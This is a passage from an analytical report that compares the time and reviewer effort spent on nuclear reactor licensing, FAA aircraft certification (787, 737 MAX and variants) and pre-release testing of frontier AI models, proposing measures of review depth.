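In November 2013 Mitsubishi asked the NRC to slow the review because it needed its engineers to help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident. The NRC agreed, lowered the project's priority and reviewed only one or two chapters at a time. The slower period still counted toward the review's official length, which had passed seven years by April 2015.

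### Why the AP1000 went faster

The AP1000's safety review took 27 months, the shortest of the completed reviews in the table. It was that fast in large part because of the earlier AP600 review, which was the longest. Both reactors are Westinghouse designs that rely on gravity and other natural forces, instead of electric pumps, for cooling in an accident.

Because the NRC had never certified a reactor of this kind, the AP600 raised new policy questions. For example, the Commission had to decide how strictly to regulate the plant's ordinary powered equipment, which could also help cool the reactor but which the safety case did not formally depend on. Modeling the passive cooling required extensive work on computer codes. The NRC also ran more of its own confirmatory tests than it had for the two earlier designs.

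The AP1000 is a larger version of the AP600, with more fuel, a longer reactor vessel and bigger steam generators. Before Westinghouse applied, NRC staff spent several months working out which of their AP600 findings still held. The NRC assigned the same reviewers where it could, and they reused parts of the AP600 evaluation. The whole process took 46 months, about half the 90 months the AP600 took.

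A company with an unfamiliar design could not expect the same speed, because the staff would have no earlier findings to reuse. The AP1000 design was also still unfinished after the 27 months. Around the time of certification in January 2006, Westinghouse told the NRC that it would seek an amendment. The company had made changes while completing more of the design, and it wanted the approval to cover sites on soft soil as well as hard rock.

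The amendment's safety review took 43 months, longer than the original design's. Meanwhile, the staff were reviewing licence applications for plants that would use the AP1000, and construction in China was revealing more changes to make. The original review and the amendment together took 101 months, slightly longer than System 80+ took from application to certification.

### The 18-month limit

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. It directs the NRC to replace its non-binding milestones with fixed deadlines. The agency must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. The 18 months start at the first required step in the process and may be paused only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order doesn't mention design certifications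 by name, but it calls for fixed deadlines for any activity an applicant requests.

To enforce the deadlines, the order requires fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants. A proposed rule on fees was still open for comment in May 2026, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh acknowledged that some of the rules the order requires would miss its 18-month target, which fell in November.

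The NRC shortened its schedules without waiting for those rules. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, new milestones took effect the day the president signed the order. The older milestones allowed up to 42 months to issue a final safety evaluation for certifying a light-water design, and 36 months for a construction permit.

The agency also began using small core teams for advanced reactors, merging some review phases and drafting safety evaluations earlier. These changes in practice matter to the timing of the 2026 permits, because most of the new regulations came too late to explain it. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a rule from October 2026 as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations finalised under the order. By then the agency had already issued two of that year's three permits for advanced reactors.

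### The construction permits of 2026

The first permit went to TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, which will use a liquid-sodium-cooled reactor. The NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in 18 months, not counting the time between the evaluation and the permit. They finished by mid-December 2025, so they must have started by June 2024, almost a year before the executive order. The order may have sped up the later part of the review, but the NRC's older schedule already allowed only 27 months.

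In September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, a permit to build a small modular reactor at Clinch River. The review took 14 months by the NRC's count, four fewer than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). That count starts in July 2025, when the formal review began. TVA had applied in May, so it waited 16 months. The staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, and the remaining three months included a public hearing.

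The Clinch River reviewers had earlier work to build on. TVA had held an early site permit since 2019, so the NRC had already found the location suitable for a nuclear plant. The reactor, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, also draws on the design and licensing basis of the ESBWR, which the NRC had taken 109 months to certify. The 14 months therefore do not measure how long it takes to assess such a reactor from scratch.

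The Long Mott plant in Texas suggests that unfamiliar reactors can also get a quick review. X-energy and the chemical company Dow plan to build four helium-cooled reactors there that hold their fuel in a bed of pebbles. The NRC had never before approved a pebble-bed reactor or a design that refuels while it runs.

World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) quotes Nieh saying the agency had "delivered on the 18-month schedule". Dow's subsidiary applied in late March 2025 and received the permit in November 2026, so the full wait was about 19 months. X-energy's chief executive gave part of the credit to reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years.

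All three approvals are construction permits, which settle less than a design certification because they can leave some safety questions for later. A company that applies to build a certified reactor does not have to reopen the questions that the certification settled. TVA will need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel at Clinch River (Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026)). Dow must still finalise the design for Long Mott and has not decided whether to build the plant.

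The older milestone of 36 months for a construction permit is therefore a fairer baseline for recent reviews than the AP600's 69 months. Comparing those 69 months with Clinch River's 14 would misleadingly suggest that the NRC now works five times as fast. The 36-month milestone covered only the safety evaluation, which took the staff 18 months for Kemmerer and about 11 for Clinch River. By that measure, the NRC has cut the time at least in half.

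The closest recent case to a design certification is the review of NuScale's US460. NuScale requested a standard design approval, in which the NRC staff review a design but the Commission does not certify it by rule. The NRC finished the review in 22 months, two months ahead of schedule and about half the time it took to review NuScale's first design. As with the AP1000, the staff already knew the company's earlier reactor.

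## How the years of an aircraft type certification are spent

A company that wants the NRC to certify a reactor must submit a largely complete design, but an aircraft manufacturer can apply to the FAA while it is still designing the aircraft. Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787, the first major airliner built mostly of composite materials, about a year before it launched the programme. The time an aircraft certification takes therefore includes much of the manufacturer's work to design, build and fix the aircraft, as well as the FAA's review.

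### The seven phases

The FAA divides the process into seven phases, and test flights belong to only one of them.

| Phase | What happens | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Standards | The applicant briefs the FAA and applies; the FAA assigns a project manager and decides how many staff it needs | Paper and meetings |
| 2. Airplane Definition | The FAA settles which rules the design must meet | Paper and meetings |
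| 3. Detail Definition | The two sides agree how the applicant will show compliance with each rule | Paper and meetings |
| 4. Build | The FAA audits the factory and its quality system | Paper and factory visits |
| 5. Test | The FAA reviews engineering data, inspects prototypes and oversees tests | Paper, ground tests and flight tests |
| 6. Certification | A final board confirms that nothing is outstanding, and the FAA issues the type certificate | Paper and meetings |
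| 7. Production | The FAA decides whether the factory can reliably build copies of the approved design | Paper and factory visits |

The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2022), its internal guide to type certification, also begins with tasks for "conceptual design" and "requirements definition", before there is an aircraft to inspect.

The test phase also involves a lot of reading. The applicant supplies safety assessments and test data, and reviewers check that individual parts, systems and the whole aircraft comply. Inspectors compare the prototypes with the drawings. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows the official inspections and flight tests to begin. If a test reveals a fault, the applicant has to correct it before the FAA can close the issue.

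The FAA and the applicant agree on a schedule for each project. The agency's rule of thumb has been five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended type certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved aircraft. Under FAA regulations, an application for a large airliner is valid for five years, unless the applicant shows at the outset that it needs longer. If the application expires, the applicant must file a new one or ask for an extension, and may then have to meet newer safety rules.

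### Writing a rule for a new battery

The second phase can continue long after the manufacturer has started building, because the FAA may still be writing special conditions for novel features. In *The Certification of the Boeing 787 Aircraft and the Lessons Learned*, Gilligan (2013), then an FAA associate administrator, told Congress how the agency wrote such conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries.

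The FAA's standard for nickel-cadmium and lead-acid batteries did not fully address the dangers of lithium-ion ones. FAA staff read the available literature on lithium batteries and considered the known hazards of the older kinds. They set out their analysis in an issue paper, a document that records a technical, regulatory or administrative problem and how the FAA and the applicant resolve it. The 787 project produced 150 of these papers.

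On 30 April 2007 the FAA published its proposed special conditions for the 787's battery for public comment, so Boeing knew by then at the latest what the FAA planned to require. The final conditions took effect in November, more than four and a half years after Boeing applied for certification and four months after it rolled out the first 787.

### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

FAA engineers review the applicant's plans and decide where their own involvement would improve safety most, rather than checking every test report themselves. For much of the remaining work, the agency relies on designees, people or organisations outside the government that it authorises to act on its behalf. Congress approved the designee programme in 1938.

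A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside the company carry out certification work for the FAA. For example, one Boeing engineer may run a test and another, with delegated authority, may find that the result satisfies the regulation. To hold an ODA, a company needs experience with FAA certification, qualified staff and an FAA-approved procedures manual. *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Elwell, 2019) reports that there were 79 ODA holders in May 2019.

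The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, including special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. In deciding what else to delegate, it considers how well the designees understand the regulations, whether the feature is new, whether adequate standards exist and how much it trusts the company. The FAA's own staff should therefore get involved when a feature is new, but can leave a familiar system largely to the manufacturer.

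Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told Congress that delegation is "not self-certification" because the FAA retains strict oversight. That is a fair description of the law. Still, the ODA holder is responsible for protecting its own authorised staff from undue pressure. In 2018, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to delegate more certification tasks.

Delegation also makes the review effort harder to count. The hours that FAA employees log presumably leave out the checking done by the manufacturer's authorised staff, so they understate the total, though the checking they leave out is less independent.

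### The Boeing 787's eight years

AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011) gives the main dates, which are enough to estimate how the time was spent.

| Stage | From | To | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application to programme launch | March 2003 | April 2004 | 13 |
| Launch to first rollout | April 2004 | July 2007 | 39 |
| Rollout to first flight | July 2007 | December 2009 | 29 |
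| First flight to type certificate | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 |
| Total | March 2003 | August 2011 | 101 |

The 787's total is about the same as the 98 months between application and certification for the ABWR and System 80+ reactors, but it measures something different, because four-fifths of it passed before the aircraft had flown. The 29 months between rollout and first flight are the clearest example of development time. Boeing postponed the flight repeatedly while it finished work that suppliers had left incomplete and, in 2009, strengthened the join between the wings and the body. Faster review would not have shortened this period, because the aircraft was not ready to fly.

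FAA technical experts logged more than 200,000 hours on the type certification, equivalent to about a dozen people working full time from application to certificate. The FAA's team included engineers, inspectors, test pilots, human factors specialists and several of the agency's chief scientists, with help from other aviation authorities and government laboratories. The agency concluded from this work that it should spend more time checking how design changes passed down Boeing's long chain of suppliers.

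In the last 20 months, six test aircraft flew more than 4,645 hours, about a quarter of them with FAA crews. Each aircraft averaged about 774 hours, or about 32 days of continuous flying, so time in the air was a small part of even the flight-test stage. Engineers also had to prepare each test, study the results and fix problems, while other tests took place on the ground. Gilligan gave a much lower figure of "over 900 hours of flight testing", which may cover only the official certification flights.

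The European regulator validated the American certificate on the day the FAA announced it. Its work must have run largely alongside the FAA's, so airlines did not have to wait for two reviews, one after the other. The White House's September 2026 request to AI developers would instead have made AISI wait for an earlier review to end before starting its own.

### What the 787's review missed

On 7 January 2013, less than a year and a half after certification, a battery overheated and started a fire in an empty Japan Airlines 787 at Boston's airport. On 16 January, the crew of an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing after warnings of a battery problem and smoke in an electrical compartment. The FAA then grounded the 787, the first time it had grounded a fleet since the DC-10 in 1979.

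The special conditions covered both the battery's function and the consequences of its failure. Gilligan said the batteries' function was not critical, because the aircraft needed their power only if some of its six generators failed. But the batteries could still catch fire, and the review's error was in assessing the consequences of failure.

In its 2014 report on the Boston fire, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had set off uncontrolled heating, which spread to the neighbouring cells. Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a short circuit, and the design had no requirements to limit them. Neither Boeing's authorised representatives nor the FAA's engineers noticed the gap when they reviewed the assessment.

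More test flying would probably not have exposed the fault. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The two failures came before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours in service, so the true rate may have been closer to once in 50,000 hours. Even at that rate, 4,645 hours of tests would most likely not have produced a failure. Reviewers had a better chance of finding the fault on the ground, by questioning Boeing's assumption about how one cell could affect the next and demanding a harsher test of it.

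Gilligan defended the certification by pointing out that the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that systems will fail and to protect the people on board when they do, and that neither incident injured anyone on board. Her point is reasonable for the landing in Japan but less persuasive for Boston, where the aircraft was parked with no one on board.

The repair took far less time than the original review. Boeing proposed changes to make a short circuit less likely, stop it from spreading between cells and contain the damage if it did. FAA specialists watched the tests, spent weeks on the detailed analysis and approved the new design on 19 April, about three months after the grounding, although nobody had established exactly what caused the short circuits. Boeing and the FAA could concentrate on one system with a known problem, and the airlines could not fly their aircraft until it was fixed.

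### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX followed a shorter route. Boeing had produced 14 variations of the 737 since the FAA certified the original in 1967, and in February 2012 the agency decided that the MAX could be another amended version. According to FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*, such an approval covers both the modification and its effect on the original design. The FAA also let Boeing's own ODA manage the project.

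Boeing applied in June 2012 and received the certificate 57 months later, in March 2017. Elwell rounded this to five years. The review time was near the top of the FAA's usual range for an amended certificate and a little over half the time the 787 took.

The MAX project included 297 certification flight tests. According to public accounts from 2019, FAA personnel worked more than 110,000 hours on the MAX and took part in 133 of those tests, or about 45%. Elwell's written testimony includes neither the hours nor the FAA's test count, so both are less certain than the dates. If the hours are right, the review was not cursory, since the FAA spent more than half as much effort on a new version of a 1960s airliner as it did on the all-new 787.

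Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automatic flight-control function pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. The crashes affected the review of later versions for years.

### The 737-7 and 737-10

The FAA certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026. Its certification programme began in 2018, the year the aircraft first flew, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA took about eight years to approve a variant of an already certified aircraft, longer than its usual range for an amended certificate and nearly as long as it took to approve the 787.

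The aircraft spent little of that time in the air. Corry (2026), in *EIGHT years later*, reports 441 test flights and 686 hours in total, fewer than 90 hours a year on average. Boeing already had about 30 completed 737-7s waiting for delivery when the approval came.

Much of the delay came from redesign and from the FAA's stricter reviews after the crashes. The FAA required Boeing to update the flight-control software, improve cockpit alerts and redesign the engine's anti-ice system to prevent overheating, as ABC News reported in *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner business, also mentioned the pandemic and the switch to new certification processes. No published figures show how much of the eight years went to Boeing's engineering and how much to the FAA's review. A required redesign counts partly as both, because the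 regulator identifies or confirms the problem and the company needs time to solve it.

The FAA certified the largest version, the 737-10, on 20 October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026) describes a wait of nearly ten years, counted from the aircraft's public unveiling in 2017 rather than from a formal application. Boeing (2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights, more than twice as many as for the 737-7. The 737-10 has an improved system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing expects to start deliveries in 2027.

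Both aircraft received amended type certificates, but approving a design does not settle every question about the factory. Boeing has opened another 737 assembly line, the North Line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company still had to complete an FAA audit before starting deliveries from it. FAA inspectors will also stay in Boeing's factories to monitor production and safety culture.

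### The 777X

The 777X, a larger long-haul airliner, still had no type certificate in early December 2026. Its main obstacle that autumn was the engine. In September, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays because the GE9X engines still lacked approval, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* on the German trade site airliners.de. Certification can therefore stall because of a component that another company makes, even if the FAA has enough people to review the rest of the aircraft.

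GE Aerospace, which makes the engine, was more optimistic. Its finance chief said that month that a durability problem with an engine seal would not delay the aircraft's planned entry into service in 2027 (KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*). By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described the certification as "heading for yet another delay". Emirates now expects its first 777X only at the end of 2027 (*Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*).

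## Calendar time, reviewer hours and depth of review

The Boeing 787's certification took 101 months and the safety review of NuScale's first reactor took 41, but reviewers spent more hours on the reactor. Any comparison with a few weeks of AI testing therefore has to count the hours reviewers worked and consider what they accomplished in that time.

### From months to hours

Reviewer effort is the product of four numbers:

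effort = reviewers × hours per working day × working days × share of time spent on the case

The share of time each reviewer spends on an application matters because specialists may work on several at once. A hundred reviewers who each spend a fifth of their time on an application put in as many hours as 20 who work on it full time.

The same formula can be used to estimate the average number of full-time reviewers from total hours and calendar time. According to AviationPros, FAA experts logged more than 200,000 hours on the 787 in the 8.4 years between application and certificate, or about 23,800 hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that equals about 13 people. Aviation Today reported testimony that certifying the 737 MAX took more than 110,000 hours of engineering and test-pilot work. Spread over 57 months, that also equals about 13 people.

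NuScale's fees give a rough estimate of the hours the NRC spent on its review. In 2018 the company expected to pay the NRC $55 million to $65 million, excluding fees for discussions before the application. At about $265 an hour, that would cover roughly 208,000 to 245,000 hours. The estimate is rough because the fees also cover contractors, who charge their own rates.

A direct count is slightly higher. Thomas Bergman, NuScale's head of regulatory affairs, told the NRC in *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021) that the finished review had taken "over a quarter million review hours" in 41 months. That is the work of about 41 full-time reviewers, three times the FAA's average on the 787.

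NuScale's review hours were at the high end for a reactor. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists six design certifications that took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours and averaged 179,395. Those figures exclude contractors' hours and any work done before the application.

Twenty evaluators testing an AI model full time for three weeks would put in 20 people × 8 hours × 15 days = 2,400 hours. Microsoft's team of more than 70 experts would have put in at least 8,400 hours on GPT-5 if they had all worked full time for three weeks, but some may have worked part time.

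| Review | Calendar time | Reviewer hours | Average full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 787 | 101 months | More than 200,000 | 13 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 57 months | More than 110,000 | 13 |
| NuScale's first design | 41 months | More than 250,000 | 41 |
| AI test (hypothetical) | 3 weeks | 2,400 | 20 |

The 787's certification lasted about 146 times as long as the hypothetical AI test and took 83 times as many reviewer hours. NuScale's review lasted about 59 times as long as the test and took 104 times as many reviewer hours. Comparing calendar time alone therefore overstates how much more effort the aircraft review took than the AI test, and understates it for the reactor review.

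A licence amendment, which changes the terms of an existing licence, may be a better comparison than a new reactor for an AI model that improves on an earlier one. The amendments on the NRC's list took 263 hours on average and 1,819 at most, less than the hypothetical AI test. But a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than a power plant changes after an amendment.

Reviewers' hours are also only a small part of the work behind an approval. NuScale spent more than two million labour hours and $500 million developing the information for its application, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. That is about eight hours of the applicant's work for each hour of review. According to the NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), the agency's fees for recent large designs had been about $50 million to $75 million. Most of the $800 million that some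 people thought it charged to approve a design was the designer's own cost of developing and testing the reactor.

AI evaluators often have to design and debug their own tests, so they spend part of their 2,400 hours producing evidence. A reactor applicant is supposed to produce most of its evidence before the review starts.

### Why adding reviewers stops helping

The June 2026 executive order on AI provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model. Thirty days contain at most 22 weekdays, or 176 working hours per person. To fit the 250,000 hours of NuScale's review into that period, the NRC would need about 1,400 full-time reviewers.

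Even with that many people, it could not finish in 30 days, because some steps have to wait for others. If everyone has to wait during those steps, the shortest possible duration is:

T ≥ S + P/N

Here T is the total duration, S is the time taken by steps that must be done in sequence, P is the time one person would need for all the work that can be divided, and N is the number of reviewers. As N grows, P/N shrinks towards zero, but S stays the same. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much adding processors can speed up a program.

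Suppose that NuScale's 250,000 hours of work could all be split among several people, and that the sequential steps took another six months. One person working 150 hours a month would need about 1,667 months to do the 250,000 hours alone.

| Reviewers | Divisible work (months) | Sequential steps (months) | Shortest duration (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 33 | 6 | 39 |
| 100 | 17 | 6 | 23 |
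| 200 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 400 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,400 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Going from 50 reviewers to 100 saves about 17 months. Going from 400 to 1,400 adds 20 times as many people but saves only three months. In practice, reviewers can work on other chapters while they wait for an answer. If all the divisible work can overlap with the waiting time, the shortest duration is the longer of S and P/N. That makes large teams somewhat more useful, but no team can finish in less than six months.

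Six months is a modest assumption. NuScale had 60 days for each answer, and at that rate two rounds of questions on one issue would take up four of the six months. Some answers took longer, and the NRC found that many of these late answers concerned the hardest issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) complained that applicants, too, often waited months to learn whether an answer was adequate. Waiting on either side lengthens a review without adding reviewer hours.

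Larger teams also need more coordination, which the formula leaves out. The NRC divided the NuScale review among specialists in many branches, who did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. NRC staff later recommended a smaller, interdisciplinary team for each new design.

The NRC has recently sped up its reviews, partly by rearranging the work. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), parallel reviews, better management and changes in how the agency worked with its advisory committee cut up to eight months from construction permit schedules.

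TerraPower's Kemmerer plant shows how this worked. *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025) describes a core team that relied heavily on audits, in which NRC staff examine an applicant's underlying documents directly. The staff reviewed 13 of TerraPower's separate technical reports at the same time as the application, and sent the agency's lawyers only the parts they thought carried the most risk. According to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*, the safety review finished ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. The NRC (2025) announced that its review of NuScale's second design also finished early and under budget.

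### Whether the hours went to safety

A review can be long without being deep if reviewers spend their hours on things that hardly matter. NEI made this case against the NRC in 2018. It counted 2,317 formal questions in the review of the ABWR, an early design, compared with 8,055 for the US EPR and 9,044 for the US-APWR. The ABWR review had 5 audits, while the US EPR had 50 and the US-APWR had 41. NEI argued that newer designs are safer and should need less scrutiny. NuScale's reactor, for example, has a third as many safety systems as a large one.

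These totals are weak evidence of waste. The two highest belong to applicants that kept changing their designs or methods during the review, which gave reviewers more to ask about. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. NuScale received far fewer questions than earlier applicants, but its review took more than 250,000 hours.

NEI's individual examples are more convincing. In one, NRC staff asked NuScale to account for a slow change in the water of the reactor's pool that would slightly strengthen one source of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The staff acknowledged that the amount might be insignificant. NuScale calculated that the source would be 0.4% stronger after 60 years of operation. That source supplied only about a thousandth of the tritium produced in the pool, so no plausible answer could have changed the safety finding.

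The Vogtle plant in Georgia is another example. Southern Nuclear, the builder, needed soil to fill an excavation, and its permit set quality criteria for the soil but also named the places it could come from. When those places ran short of soil, the NRC would not let the company dig elsewhere on the site until the permit was amended. The NRC took four days to review the request and asked no questions, but the project lost six weeks.

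In its 2022 reply, the NRC attributed much of the extra work on NuScale to the application. The company had not finished designing the plant's piping when it applied, and it did the required calculations while the staff were reviewing the rest. It also made substantial design changes during the review, some to complete the design and some in response to the staff's concerns. These changes concerned the emergency valves, possible instability in the steam generators, and the containment's response to certain accidents. The staff had to examine each change and run some analyses of their own.

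The two sides disagree most sharply about very unlikely accidents. NRC staff wanted NuScale's radiation dose calculation to include possible leaks from the system that monitors combustible gas after an accident. Bergman objected that, by the company's estimate, the accident would happen less than once in three billion years. He cited the dispute as a prime example of unnecessary regulation. The NRC listed the potential leakage among the notable issues that led to design changes during the review. The staff eventually proposed leaving the matter out of the certification so the review could finish on time.

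NuScale's estimate came from its own risk assessment, which was one of the things under review. By Bergman's account, the staff said they had to understand very unlikely accidents before they could trust that assessment. That was reasonable, even if NuScale's estimate was right and the work proved unnecessary, because Boeing had badly underestimated the failure rate of the 787's battery. This reasoning does not justify the tritium question, because even a large error in the estimate would have made no difference there.

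The NRC conceded part of NEI's argument, acknowledging in its report that effort in some areas may have been out of proportion to the risk. The agency had no effective way to compare spending with risk and progress during the review, and it exceeded its internal estimates. As a result, it is hard to say how many of the 250,000 hours were wasted.

The 737 MAX presents the opposite problem, a review that took many hours and still missed something vital. Aviation Today (2019) reported that FAA staff took part in some test flights of MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both crashes. FreightWaves' *Senators blast FAA ‘stonewalling’ 737 MAX investigation* reports that Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told senators that Boeing had supplied "incomplete and fragmented" information. He also said that the FAA had made mistakes in its oversight and that people had not understood the full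 implications of the flight-control system as the design changed. More hours of review would have helped only if someone had spent them on that system after the changes.

### Better measures of depth

#### Share of important claims checked

Reviewers could report what share of a developer's safety claims they checked independently. They cannot check everything, so they have to choose what to check. Bergman reported that NuScale made about two million pages available for the NRC's review, or seven and a half minutes per page if reviewers had done nothing but read. When the NRC reviews the structure of a reactor building, it examines "critical sections", such as places under high stress or with an unusual design. If the designer has used sound methods there, reviewers have some reason to trust the rest of the structure.

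The claims need weights, because otherwise reviewers could get a high score by checking the easy ones. Suppose a developer makes nine minor claims, each with a weight of 1, and one vital claim with a weight of 11. A team that checks only the nine minor claims covers 90% of the claims but 45% of the weight.

The FAA was present on 45% of the MAX's test flights, but this is a share of flights, not of claims checked. An inspector can watch a system work as intended without checking the assumption that pilots will respond correctly when it fails. Checks can also go out of date, so if the developer changes a system, the claims that depend on it should count as unchecked until someone checks them again.

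A useful score would also show which claims reviewers had checked while the developer could still act on the answer. Kemmerer's construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature, because the applicant did not ask for that. King's paper leaves those findings to the operating licence. One issue still open is the plant's "functional containment", which uses a set of barriers, instead of a conventional containment building, to hold in radioactive material. The NRC's advisory committee supported the permit but listed this among the subjects that need special attention later. Edwin Lyman, a critic quoted by Wyoming Public Media (2025), argues that adding a physical containment once construction has begun would be "utterly impractical".

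To apply this to AI, a developer would first have to write down its claims, such as that a model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help, or that its safeguards stop a determined user from getting instructions for a weapon. Testers could then report which claims they had tested, which they had accepted on the developer's word, and which had changed since the test.

#### Completed rounds of repair

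Another measure is the number of cycles in which reviewers found a fault, the developer fixed it and reviewers tested the repair. NuScale's emergency valves and the 787's battery both needed fixing and retesting. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but the cycle is complete only when someone has attacked the repaired version.

More cycles of testing, repair and retesting don't always mean a better review, since a badly designed product will need more of them. Better measures are how many serious faults were still open at approval or release, how many repairs had not been retested, and whether the last round of testing found anything new. A team whose access ends on the day it reports its first fault cannot retest the repair, so it cannot complete a cycle however many hours it has worked.

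#### Problems found before and after

The most direct test of a review is to compare the number of serious problems it caught with the number found later. If reviewers find 12 before approval and users find 4 in the following year, the review caught 75% of the problems known by then. Software engineers use a similar figure, called defect removal efficiency.

Comparing industries this way requires care because their products get different amounts of use. A certified reactor that nobody has built will have no operating failures, whether its review was good or bad. A popular AI model can have millions of users within days, many of them trying to get round its safeguards, so people find its faults much sooner. A fair comparison would count only serious problems and adjust for use, for example by counting failures per million flight hours for aircraft.

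It also arrives too late to help with the decision on that product. Two teams that test separately can get an earlier estimate by comparing their results. Suppose one team finds 12 serious faults and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the serious faults, which suggests a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams know of 16, so about four remain.

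Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, some faults are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find those, so the true number left is probably higher than four.

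## Which parts of testing an AI model cannot be hurried

Extra people, computing power and preparation can shorten most of the work of testing a frontier model. They save much less time on long runs by AI agents, trials with human participants, and repairs that only the developer can make.

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave rough durations for three tiers of testing, though tests have grown longer since then. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that needed manual work took one to two weeks, while full expert attacks and trials with human participants could take several weeks. AISI planned to use a slower tier only when a faster one produced a worrying or surprising result, so these times would add up for a model that raised concerns.

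### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score, and it gives testers a quick, broad view of what a model can do. Because the tasks are separate, testers with enough computing power can run them all at once. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, reports that runs on many software benchmarks take minutes or, at most, hours. Runs can also be cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

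Those hours do not include building the benchmark or connecting it to the model. Testers can do most of this work beforehand, but a new model can still cause new problems. For example, the US and UK institutes had to run their tests twice because o1 had trouble with tools.

Testers can also do fewer runs, though this doesn't shorten the longest one. They normally repeat each task because a model's results vary, and AISI has built a tool that stops the repetition once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes trials in which the tool cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what testers most need to know about.

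### Elicitation and computing budget

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not bring it out. During elicitation, testers read records of failed attempts, work out what held the model back, change the prompts or tools, and try again. Several people can pursue different ideas at once, but each attempt at an idea depends on the result of the previous one.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may process on each task. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when AISI raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million in 2026, this horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models.

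The same models therefore looked about seven times less capable at the smaller budget. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where AISI's trend line for the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how general this effect is. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten attempts at each task, and added AISI's earlier results on hacking. In half of the new attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On 12 hard mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. On a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. The gain on a medical benchmark was just as small.

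A larger token budget is therefore not always worth the time. It seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Hacking is one such case. All ten models that AISI tested on its shorter hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so AISI had measured only a minimum level of ability for them.

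### Tasks that take an agent days

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts agents at several times human speed on tasks they complete, but a task that would take a person months can still take an agent days.

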